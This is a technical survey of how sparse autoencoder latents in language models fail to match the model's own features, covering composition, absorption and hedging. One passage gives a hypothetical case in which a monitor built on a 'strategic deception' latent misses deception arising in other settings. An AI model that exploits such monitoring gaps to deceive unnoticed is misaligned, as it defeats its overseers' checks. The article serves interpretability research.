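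The real meta-SAE is short of space in this way. It has 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents, and each latent uses four, so the average meta-latent serves about 85 latents. The meta-SAE can represent what Einstein has in common with other things, but it has little room for anything that belongs to Einstein alone. Such a part would be in the unexplained 45% of the variance. That 45% might instead consist of further shared parts that did not fit into four meta-latents, or of noise from the original SAE's training. The explained variance does not distinguish between these possibilities.

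GPT-2 plausibly needs a part specific to Einstein, because "scientist", "German" and "famous" together are not enough to predict "relativity" over another physicist's best-known theory. If the Einstein direction contains the shared parts plus a part of its own, the latent is composed, but an inventory of the network's features would still need an entry for Einstein, and the meta-SAE's list does not include one.

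The same question arises for "the" in mathematical prose, which Till thought might be a combination of "the" and "mathematics". A network often doesn't need a separate feature for such a pairing. If "the" raises the scores of nouns as the next word and "mathematics" raises the scores of mathematical terms, then adding the two favours mathematical nouns. A separate feature is useful when the pairing has effects that the sum doesn't capture. Even then, its decoder direction could overlap with those of "the" and "mathematics", so a meta-SAE might decompose the latent whether or not the network uses a separate feature.

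A reader of the blog post raised a related objection, that one could probably train a smaller, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE. One of the authors replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. This very high standard would rule out an ideal SAE for any network that places its features for related things close together, which a network may well do if it treats related things in similar ways. The post itself makes a more cautious claim, that the meta-latents may be no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size.

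### The match with smaller SAEs

The other main evidence comes from comparing meta-latents with the latents of ordinary SAEs. Many of the 2,304 meta-latents closely match a latent in a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar latent from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, which made reconstruction of the decoder directions only slightly worse. They infer that the large SAE's latents are compositions of the small SAE's latents.

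This does rule out that the meta-latents are peculiar to the meta-SAE, since two procedures with different training data arrived at similar directions. But both had to summarise roughly the same space with a few thousand directions, and a good summary of that size might consist of broad averages over families of narrower features. In the example of the 100 scientists, a small SAE would probably also learn $s$. So we would expect the match whether the small SAE had found the simple features or only coarse versions of the real ones.

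Bussmann and colleagues reported another result that resembles composition, though they suspected it was largely due to their training data. They trained one meta-SAE on the decoders of eight SAEs of different sizes. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" used one meta-latent. In the next larger SAE, that latent split into seven, which combined the same meta-latent with others. This fits Till's account of feature splitting. But directions found in the small SAEs tend to recur in the larger ones, so they appeared more often in the meta-SAE's training data, and it was more likely to learn a separate meta-latent for each.

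Stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues support the role of sparsity more directly. Replacing latents of a smaller SAE with their counterparts from a larger one almost always lowered L0. Combined latents would lower L0, but so would any narrow latent that fits its inputs well enough to make its neighbours unnecessary.

### Can activations settle the question?

A different method may not remove the difficulty. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but little evidence for the much stronger claim that a large enough catalogue of interpretable directions would completely describe a network (*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, 2024).

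Part of Smith's argument concerns which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be simple or a kind of dog with some additions. We can't tell from the concepts alone which of these a network uses. Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may differ from one computation to another. In small models, he found several latents that carried whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular grammatical computation. The passages that activated those latents most strongly suggested a narrower meaning, so a researcher who labelled the latents from these passages alone would have missed their role in that computation.

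If Smith is right, whether a latent is composed depends on what later layers do with its direction. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, develops this into a general objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. An SAE trained on one layer's activations is optimised to find only the first kind.

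One example in the post is a layer of ten neurons that takes a number $x$ and approximates $x^2$. The rest of the network uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum of neurons that gives $x^2$. As $x$ varies, the activations trace a path through that space. An SAE trained on them would return several directions that fit the path, but probably not the one the network uses, because that direction is determined by the output weights, which the SAE isn't given.

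A co-author's comment on the post gives a simple calculation of when an SAE should learn composed latents. Suppose the inputs combine two independent sets of features, with $k$ features from each set active at a time. Representing the features separately then takes $2k$ active latents, and representing them as pairs takes $k^2$. With one colour and one shape, pairs need one active latent and separate features need two. With two features from each set, both options need four, and with three from each, separate features need six and pairs need nine. So SAEs should not always learn combinations. But this calculation depends only on how often features occur together. The network could use the separate features where pairs are sparser, or the pairs where separate features are sparser, and a method that minimises L0 would get both cases wrong.

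*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a hypothetical case in which the difference would matter. An SAE trained on a language model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk learns a latent for "strategic deception", but the model has no such feature. Its deception arises from a feature for power dynamics and some others, which happen to occur together in these games. Someone monitoring the latent would miss deception that arises from the same features in another setting. The post proposes a demanding test of whether a researcher can tell five real SAE latents from five made-up ones with similar properties, using the model's weights and its behaviour on individual prompts but not the dataset.

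One of the two main replies from commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* was that researchers can already check whether a direction matters to a model by changing it and watching the output. This helps rule out directions that the model ignores completely, but it is less useful for composed latents. As another commenter pointed out, a direction that is merely close to a real feature will also have an effect. Adding "blue square" to the activations also adds "blue", so the output should change in the expected way whether or not the model has a feature for the combination.

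The second reply was that a composed latent does little harm. If an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", and red things are always one or the other, then adding up the effects of the two latents gives the effect of "red". On this view, the SAE has described the same content at another level of detail, and the commenter doubted that a model thinks in terms like "red" and "square" at all. An author of the post answered that the same argument would defend individual neurons, which also contain all the information. A decomposition is meant to do the job of working out, from later computation, how to recombine them. The commenter replied that human-readable pieces in the wrong arrangement are still far more useful than unreadable ones.

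That last point seems right, but the sum works only if the SAE has a latent for every kind of red thing and someone knows which latents to add. This is easy with two shapes, but "the" appears in thousands of contexts, some too rare to have a latent, so its sum would be incomplete and hard to assemble. Whether a composed latent is an error therefore depends on what it is taken to describe. "Blue square" accurately describes the input, but it is wrong as a description of the network's own units if later layers use the colour and the shape separately.

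### Editing the parts of a city

One experiment in the original blog post bears on that condition. Bussmann and colleagues tried to change the country, continent, language and currency that GPT-2 predicts for Tokyo. The SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and swapping them changed all four attributes. The meta-SAE splits the Tokyo latent into four parts and the Paris latent into five. Removing some of Tokyo's parts and adding one of Paris's made the model favour French and the euro but left the country and continent in place. If the latent were an indivisible unit for the model, changing part of it should not change some attributes without the others.

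The experiment was informal, covering three large cities and measuring only the probabilities of the relevant words. Some of the changes were marginal, and many combinations of attributes could not be edited at all. The authors tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, more than a hundred in all, so some successes could be luck. One of the meta-latents that moved Tokyo to France was for words ending in "-us", which the authors found an unsatisfying explanation. Still, this is the right kind of test for composition, because it checks whether the model responds to the parts separately. A version with many cities, and with random splits of the same latents for comparison, would be much more informative than another set of plausible labels.

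### Latents that fire together

Meta-SAEs are used to look for several simple parts inside one latent. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom instead looked for a single meaning spread over several latents. They studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small and for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They scored each pair of latents by the number of tokens on which both fired, divided by the number on which at least one did, then removed the links between low-scoring pairs to leave clusters of latents.

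Most latents did not belong to any cluster, and clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. Clarke and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggests that researchers can interpret most latents in a large SAE separately. Part of the decline is expected by chance. If about 30 latents fire on each token whatever the dictionary size, two unrelated latents would fire together on about one token in 650 with 768 latents, but on one in 2.7 million with 49,152. However, Clarke and colleagues also compared their counts with chance, and found that latents that fired together more often than chance became less common too.

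Low co-occurrence in a large SAE is not evidence that its latents are atomic, because composed latents could also produce it. If an SAE replaced its simple latents with combinations, as the nine-latent SAE for coloured shapes did, its latents would co-occur less and so look more independent.

The clusters show that labels for individual latents can mislead. One cluster in Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. It has a latent for "some of" and another for "all of", and the two fire together on "most of". The text tends to read "many of" when the "some of" latent is relatively stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is. The cluster therefore carries information about "most of" without having a separate latent for it. In an SAE for the same layer with an average L0 of 22 instead of about 80, the corresponding cluster formed more distinct categories, which fits the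 idea that stronger pressure towards sparsity favours a latent for each combination.

Another cluster, in the first layer of GPT-2, has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second latent for Tuesday. When the eighth latent fires together with another day's latent, it indicates that the token has no space before it, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. This role isn't apparent from the examples that activate it most strongly.

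Some clusters are not compositions. For example, latents for different senses of a word, such as "how" in "how are you?" and in "how tough this is", also fire together when the context leaves the sense open. A commenter on *Broken Latents* suggested that the shape of a cluster might distinguish the two cases, since compositions often have one central latent linked to all the others. The commenter also gave a counterexample, a GPT-2 cluster that seems to encode a character's position in a web address through combinations of latents but has no central latent. These patterns are correlations between an SAE's latents, so they do not establish how the network itself stores the information. Finding out whether GPT-2 uses the eighth latent to detect a missing space would take an intervention like the one on Tokyo.

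## General latents that fall silent when a specific one fires

One of the parts that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2's Einstein latent was for words starting with a capital E. If GPT-2 represents a word's first letter along its own direction, an SAE may also have a latent for "starts with E", which we would expect to fire on "Einstein". But the Einstein latent already adds the E direction to the reconstruction, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by keeping the general one off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The specific latent absorbs the general feature's direction and fires in place of the general latent. The Arabic-script latent that stayed off on "al-" may be an early example.

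### A saving with no loss of accuracy

Let P be a general feature with direction $p$, and C a specific feature with direction $c$ that never occurs without P. For example, P could be "starts with S" and C the word "short". When both are present, with strengths $z_P$ and $z_C$, the activation vector can be split in two ways:

$$z_P\,p + z_C\,c \;=\; (z_P - z_C)\,p + z_C\,(c + p)$$

On the left, each feature has its own latent. On the right, the latent for C has the decoder vector $c + p$, and the latent for P supplies only the difference in strength. If the strengths are equal, P's latent can stay off and the reconstruction is still exact. When P occurs without C, $z_C$ is zero and P's latent fires as usual.

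In Till's example of two independent features, the SAE needed three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both". Here "only C" never happens, so two latents cover the remaining cases. The SAE would need two latents anyway, so absorption adds none to the dictionary. Absorption is also easier for the encoder. C's latent can measure the strength along $c$ and P's latent can measure the strength along $p - c$, so neither needs a threshold as the "both" latent did.

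Chanin and colleagues prove that even a small amount of absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose C's decoder vector includes a share $\delta$ of P's direction, and both features have strength 1. P's latent then fires at $1-\delta$ and C's at 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty on an input with both features is $2-\delta$. The proof allows C's decoder vector to be longer than 1, which L1 training normally prevents. If its length is limited to 1, the penalty is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta=1$. L0 drops from 2 to 1 only at $\delta=1$, when P's latent stops firing.

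Absorption doesn't worsen the reconstruction in this idealised case, so any positive sparsity penalty favours it. A weaker penalty makes it harder for a composed latent to displace a rare feature, but it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on four perpendicular features with an L1 weight of only 0.00003. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. The other two latents were unaffected.

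They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Inputs had 2.14 active features on average, but the SAE could use only two latents per input. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, so the limit strongly favored absorption. An SAE that could use more latents than its inputs need might behave differently.

### When the general latent fires weakly

If strengths vary, P's latent may weaken instead of going silent. The same identity works with any fixed amount $r$ of P's direction in C's decoder vector:

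$$z_P\,p + z_C\,c \;=\; (z_P - r z_C)\,p + z_C\,(c + r p)$$

Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of P in their toy data and kept C at 1. When the two occurred together, P's latent fired at 0.22 for a P of strength 1, at 0.12 for 0.9, and not at all for 0.75. An $r$ of about 0.78 reproduces all three values. P's latent supplied only the part of P that C's latent did not, so its activation was a poor measure of P's strength. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

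The effect also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. When C occurred without P 5% of the time, P's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. C's latent still included some of P's direction, so on inputs with C alone, the SAE wrongly added a little of P.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in language models. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as that "tartan" has the first letter T, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. Spelling suits the purpose because the right answer is always clear and the hierarchy is exact, since every instance of "short" starts with S. The model was also good at the task, which was a reason to expect that its activations contained first-letter information.

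Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. For each probe, they picked the SAE latent with the most similar encoder direction. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest, and choosing the latent by its accuracy as a classifier gave nearly the same results. Most of the SAEs they tested came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, and these had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

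No SAE latent matched the probes. In one example, from a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short" with a leading space, although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

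The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. A probe can find information that the model ignores, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the others. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder direction before repeating the test, the effect disappeared. The model therefore uses the S direction to spell "short", and the SAE has assigned that direction to the latent for the word.

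### Counting absorbed tokens

A letter latent can also fall silent because of ordinary feature splitting rather than absorption. In one layer 0 SAE, the letter L has two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase, and someone who knows about both can still detect every L. Chanin and colleagues therefore allowed a letter to have several main latents. They fitted probes to a growing number of latents, continuing as long as each new one raised F1 by more than 0.03.

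They then took the words that the original probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. A word counted as absorbed if zeroing one latent hurt its spelling more than zeroing any other, by at least 1.0 in the letter score, and if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe exceeded 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

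Chanin and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that a wide range of values works about as well. For a typical absorbed word, zeroing the absorbing latent lowered the score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The metric probably undercounts absorption, because it misses words for which several latents share the letter's direction, as well as all partial absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it answers, so changing activations at the word has little effect.

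Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell with L0, and it had no obvious relation to the layer. The effect of size makes sense because the "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on "short" only if the SAE has a latent for "short", and a larger dictionary has room for more latents that specific. The effect of L0 probably depends on varying feature strengths. When strengths vary, keeping the general latent fully silent causes some reconstruction error, which a stronger push towards sparsity is more likely to outweigh.

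Absorption rates also differed widely between letters. A letter's frequency explains only a little of this variation, at least in the one SAE where *C²R* (2026), a paper on a proposed remedy, compared the two. The rank correlation was 0.40, and the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%.

### Precision and recall

Absorption lowers a latent's recall, the share of S words on which it fires, but not its precision. When latent 6510 fires, the word may well start with S, but when it doesn't fire, that is much weaker evidence that the word starts with another letter. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so they don't see the words it misses. The exceptions are also hard to guess. "Short" is one because this SAE happens to have a latent for it, not because of how it is spelled.

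Raising L0 does not solve this, because Gemma Scope SAEs with higher L0 had higher recall but lower precision. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as ideal, because the best L0 differed between letters. For rare letters such as Z, the lowest available L0 was best.

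Low recall also matters for editing a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma predicted by zeroing the latent for the true first letter and activating the latent for another. This worked fairly well on average in the best SAEs, but the prediction changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, because on an absorbed word the true letter's latent is already at zero and the word's own latent still adds the letter's direction to the activations.

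### Measurements without ablation

Later studies mostly use a cheaper score, partly because ablation is slow and fails in late layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, measures how much of a letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, (d_i \cdot w)}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, (d_i \cdot w) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, (d_i \cdot w)}$$

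Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $a_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The score allows for several absorbing latents at once and captures partial absorption, but it no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses the information in those latents.

Chanin and colleagues published their rates as plots, but Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give numbers for layer 7 of GPT-2 in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proposed a new kind of SAE and trained standard ones for comparison. They call a letter fully absorbed on a word if all its main latents are silent and another latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction. The table gives the percentage of correctly probed words on which the letter was fully absorbed.

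| Latents | SAE type | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | TopK | 17.0 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| 12,288 | BatchTopK | 20.7 | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| 24,576 | TopK | 22.0 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| 24,576 | BatchTopK | 14.8 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| 49,152 | TopK | 25.5 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| 49,152 | BatchTopK | 19.0 | 16.7 | 33.6 |

The rates run from 11% to 34%, so absorption is not rare. They broadly fall as L0 rises for TopK, as Chanin and colleagues found, but mostly rise for BatchTopK. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. As the dictionary grows, the TopK rate at an L0 of 60 rises from 17.0% to 25.5%, but the BatchTopK rate at an L0 of 120 falls from 28.8% to 16.7%. The standard deviations across seeds reach 5.4 points, too small to explain the opposite trends with L0. The trends Chanin and colleagues reported therefore may not hold for every type of SAE, though the two studies also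 differ in model and in how they score absorption.

Partial absorption may be even more common. Dalili and Mahdavi tested an existing SAE for Mistral-7B, a larger language model. They found full absorption on 17.0% of words, but an average score of 66.1% on a measure that includes partial absorption. So in most cases at least one main latent fired, but other latents contributed most of the letter's direction.

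### Beyond spelling

First letters could be a special case, since a typical token is a whole word and an SAE can easily give a common word its own latent. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, and used ordinary text instead of spelling prompts. For each family, they trained a probe to detect any member, then looked for the SAE's main latents for the family. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, full absorption was 25.0% for TopK and 29.6% for BatchTopK, close to the rates for letters in the same SAEs. The average score including partial absorption was over 50% for both, about twice that for letters. The TopK figures are imprecise, with standard deviations of 14 and 18 points over three seeds.

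These results are harder to interpret than those for letters, because GPT-2 may not have a general feature for every family. A probe for "colour" can work by adding up separate features for red, blue and so on. If the network stores colours only as separate features, an SAE with a latent for each colour is correct. The scoring rule reduces the risk of wrongly counting this as absorption, because a latent for a common colour would raise F1 enough to count as one of the family's main latents. A latent for an uncommon colour might not, and its words would then count as absorbed. An ablation like the one on "short" would test whether the model uses the family's direction on those words.

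*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested recall without a probe. It generated new text resembling the passages that activate a latent and checked whether the latent fired. This test covers all kinds of meaning, not just spelling. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) had poor recall by this test, firing on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

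The test does not show why a latent stayed silent, and absorption is only one possible reason. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive score can still stay silent because $k$ others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this rank interference. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies the same problem with paraphrases, where rewording a sentence can push a latent just below the cutoff without changing the sentence's meaning. The latents that displace it need not carry its direction. Diagnosing absorption therefore requires finding the missing direction in another latent, as both the original metric and the later scores are meant to do.

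### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

If a penalty is strong enough, an SAE may instead do better to keep only the general latent and drop the specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this happens and also calls it absorption.

In their model, each specific feature has the direction $p + \alpha r_i$. The part $p$ is common to the whole family, say fruit, and $r_i$ is particular to one member, such as apple. All these parts are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the particular part. When $k$ members are active at once, the activation vector is

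$$x = k\,p + \alpha \sum_{i\,\text{active}} r_i$$

Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using $k$ specific latents reconstructs $x$ exactly and costs $\lambda k$. Using one shared latent for $p$, at activation $k$, costs only $\lambda$ in sparsity but loses the $k$ particular parts, each with a squared length of $\alpha^2$. Its total cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when $\lambda(k-1) > \alpha^2 k$, or

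$$\lambda \;>\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as $k$ grows. There is no threshold for one active member, because the shared latent saves nothing and still loses information.

That last case separates this result from the first-letter experiments, where a token can be "short" or "snake" but not both. Only one specific feature is active at a time, so the formula never favours the shared latent. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe still happens, and in the ideal case any positive penalty favours it. The specific latent remains, the general one goes silent and the reconstruction stays exact. In the case Zhang, Yuan and colleagues describe, the specific latents disappear, so the SAE can no longer distinguish an apple from a pear.

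Zhang, Yuan and colleagues distinguish the two meanings, but they attribute the kind that Chanin and colleagues measured to the dynamics of L1 training. Those dynamics cannot be the whole explanation, because Chanin and colleagues also found this kind in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

The threshold comes from comparing only two strategies, and a third can beat the shared latent. When an apple and a pear are both active and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shared latent leaves a squared error of 0.5. The apple latent alone, at an activation of 1.8, leaves 0.45 for the same sparsity penalty. With two active members, one specific latent beats the shared latent for every value of $\alpha$, so the shared latent is not the best choice even past the threshold.

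In synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch between the two strategies to within 15% in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the check compared the losses of the same two strategies. Training TopK SAEs on such data was a better test, and the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues preregistered a test for an SAE on Pythia-160m, a small open model. They estimated a threshold for each of 50 word families and predicted that families with lower thresholds would more often share a single top latent. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to the effect of family size and developed a new measure, which compares how closely decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how closely they match its members'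 directions. On families not used to develop it, the new measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. This is decent evidence that the dictionaries reflect real word families, but not evidence of the threshold itself, because these TopK SAEs have no penalty $\lambda$ to compare with the formula.

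## Latents that mix correlated features

Combined latents and absorption arise because training rewards an SAE for using fewer active latents, but latents can also mix features without that reward. If an SAE has too few latents to give a feature its own, it can lower its reconstruction error by adding some of that feature's direction to the latents of features that tend to occur with it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

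### One latent, two features

Suppose a latent fires at 1 whenever feature A is present. Feature B accompanies A a fraction $p$ of the time and has no latent of its own. Their directions $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. If the latent's decoder vector is $a + \beta b$, the squared error is $(1-\beta)^2$ when B is present and $\beta^2$ when it is absent, so the average is

$$p(1-\beta)^2 + (1-p)\beta^2$$

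The average error is smallest at $\beta = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$. A pure latent, with $\beta = 0$, has an error of $p$. If B accompanies A 20% of the time, mixing in a fifth of B lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.16. The mixed latent is never exactly right, since it adds some of B when B is absent and too little when B is present, but its average error is lower than the pure latent's.

The result depends on squaring, which penalizes one large error more than several small ones. If the loss were the plain distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, the average loss would be $p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\beta$, and the pure latent would be best whenever $p$ is below one half. The blog post that preceded the paper, also called *Feature hedging*, tested this by switching from squared to unsquared error partway through training. In small toy models the mixing disappeared, which is good evidence that squared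 error causes it. The switch failed when correlations were stronger or when A never occurred alone, and it made no noticeable difference to SAEs for language models.

An SAE also has a decoder bias, which it adds to every reconstruction. The bias works like a latent that is always on, so it hedges too. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on two independent features in 50 dimensions, with A active on 25% of inputs and B on 20%. The latent recovered A cleanly, but the bias contained B at a strength of 0.2, its average activation across inputs.

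Once the bias supplies a baseline amount of B, the latent for A only has to supply the difference that A makes. If the latent still fires at 1 exactly when A is present, the best share of B is

$$\beta = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The table compares this with what the one-latent SAEs learned when Chanin and colleagues varied the relation between the features.

| Relation of B to A | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | Calculated share of B | Trained latent |
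|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Pure |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Includes some of B |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Includes some of B if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Includes a negative amount of B |

The calculation predicts the correct sign in all four cases but not always the correct size. In the second case, B's share of the trained latent was about a quarter of A's, and with a positive correlation it was only slightly smaller. The calculation assumes that how strongly the latent fires doesn't depend on B. But the trained encoders also responded to B, so the latents fired more strongly when B was present, which favors a larger share of B.

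A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only when the correlation was positive and weak enough. In that case, the mixed latent also fires a little when B occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. If B occurs only with A, there is no extra activity to discourage. If the correlation is negative, B's presence makes the latent fire less, so the penalty doesn't discourage the mixing either.

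Adding a second latent eliminated hedging for both the positive and the negative correlation, even at the low L1 penalty where the one-latent SAE had hedged. Hedging is therefore caused partly by having too few latents. A second latent does not help in the same way when B occurs only with A, because absorption then replaces hedging.

chanind and Till's earlier SAE, with five latents for 20 independent features, had recovered five of the features exactly. *Feature hedging* describes a similar test with random correlations. The five latents still mostly followed the five commonest features, but they also contained parts of all the others. The mixing became much worse when the unrepresented features occurred on 15% of inputs instead of 10%.

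### Evidence from language models

To detect hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked at how an SAE's old latents change when it gets new ones. If an old latent contains part of a feature that then gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part.

They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 250 million tokens. They made a copy of each SAE with 64 extra latents and trained both versions for another 250 million tokens. For each old latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions. They subtracted the amount that lay in the space spanned by 64 random directions and called the average over all old latents the hedging degree. They used decoder directions because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

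The hedging degree fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. It was especially high in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. The degree varied little across layers. L1 SAEs showed less hedging than BatchTopK SAEs, as the toy result on positive correlation would suggest.

In one example of what the measure is meant to detect, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets (CSS files) in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Since "rel" can also introduce other kinds of file, the old latent had apparently included some of "style sheet" because the two often occur together.

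The evidence for hedging seems good, but the hedging degree is a poor guide to how impure a wide SAE's latents are. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent SAE by 50%, but a 65,536-latent SAE by only 0.1%. In the wide SAE, most old latents may have little to do with any of the 64 new features. The average could therefore fall with width even if each latent still contained as much of the features that lack their own latent. The random baseline may also be too low, because continued training probably moves latents mainly along directions in which the activations vary a lot. New latents tend to lie along those directions too, but random directions don't.

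### When too few latents may fire

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate them all at once. *Sparse but Wrong* studies this case in toy models with a "true L0", the average number of features active on an input.

In the smallest model, each of five perpendicular features was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature, but none of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, they mixed in a negative component of the first feature. When there was no correlation, each latent continued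 to represent only its own feature.

The paper proves that the correct solution is unstable under these conditions. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both active, but the limit on active latents cuts off $j$'s latent. Tilting the direction of $i$'s latent slightly towards $j$ recovers some of the missing feature. If the tilt is $\varepsilon$ and both features have strength 1, the squared error on such an input falls by about $2\varepsilon$. On other inputs where $i$'s latent fires, the tilt raises the error by at most about $2\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error falls by about 0.02 when $j$'s latent is cut off and rises by at most about 0.0002 otherwise, so the tilt lowers the average error even if the cut-off affects only about 1% of the inputs where $i$'s latent fires. A smaller tilt would lower the average error even if the cut-off were rarer.

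The proof does not explain the whole experiment. It predicts a positive tilt for any two features that sometimes occur together in this way, but the SAEs learned no mixture for uncorrelated features and a negative one for negatively correlated features. The paper attributes the sign to the correlation, but the relevant term in the proof is the product of two positive strengths, so it is positive whatever the correlation. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, is the likely explanation. As in the one-latent case, the bias can supply the average amount of a feature, and the latents then correct for its correlations.

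A larger model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE was limited to an L0 of 5, every latent was impure, especially those for common features. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0.

This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0. Below the true L0, this method would rank a mixed dictionary above a perfect one. A related post, *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, concludes that the only valid L0 is the true one.

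### When too many may fire

Latents also mixed features when L0 was too high, but for a different reason. Suppose only A is active and the SAE may use two latents. One latent along $a + b$ and another along $a - b$ can together reconstruct A exactly, so a latent along $a$ would not lower the error on this input. With L0 set to 18 in the 50-feature model, the SAE still learned many correct latents alongside the mixed ones. In another toy model, from *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, setting L0 too high most harmed the latents for rare features.

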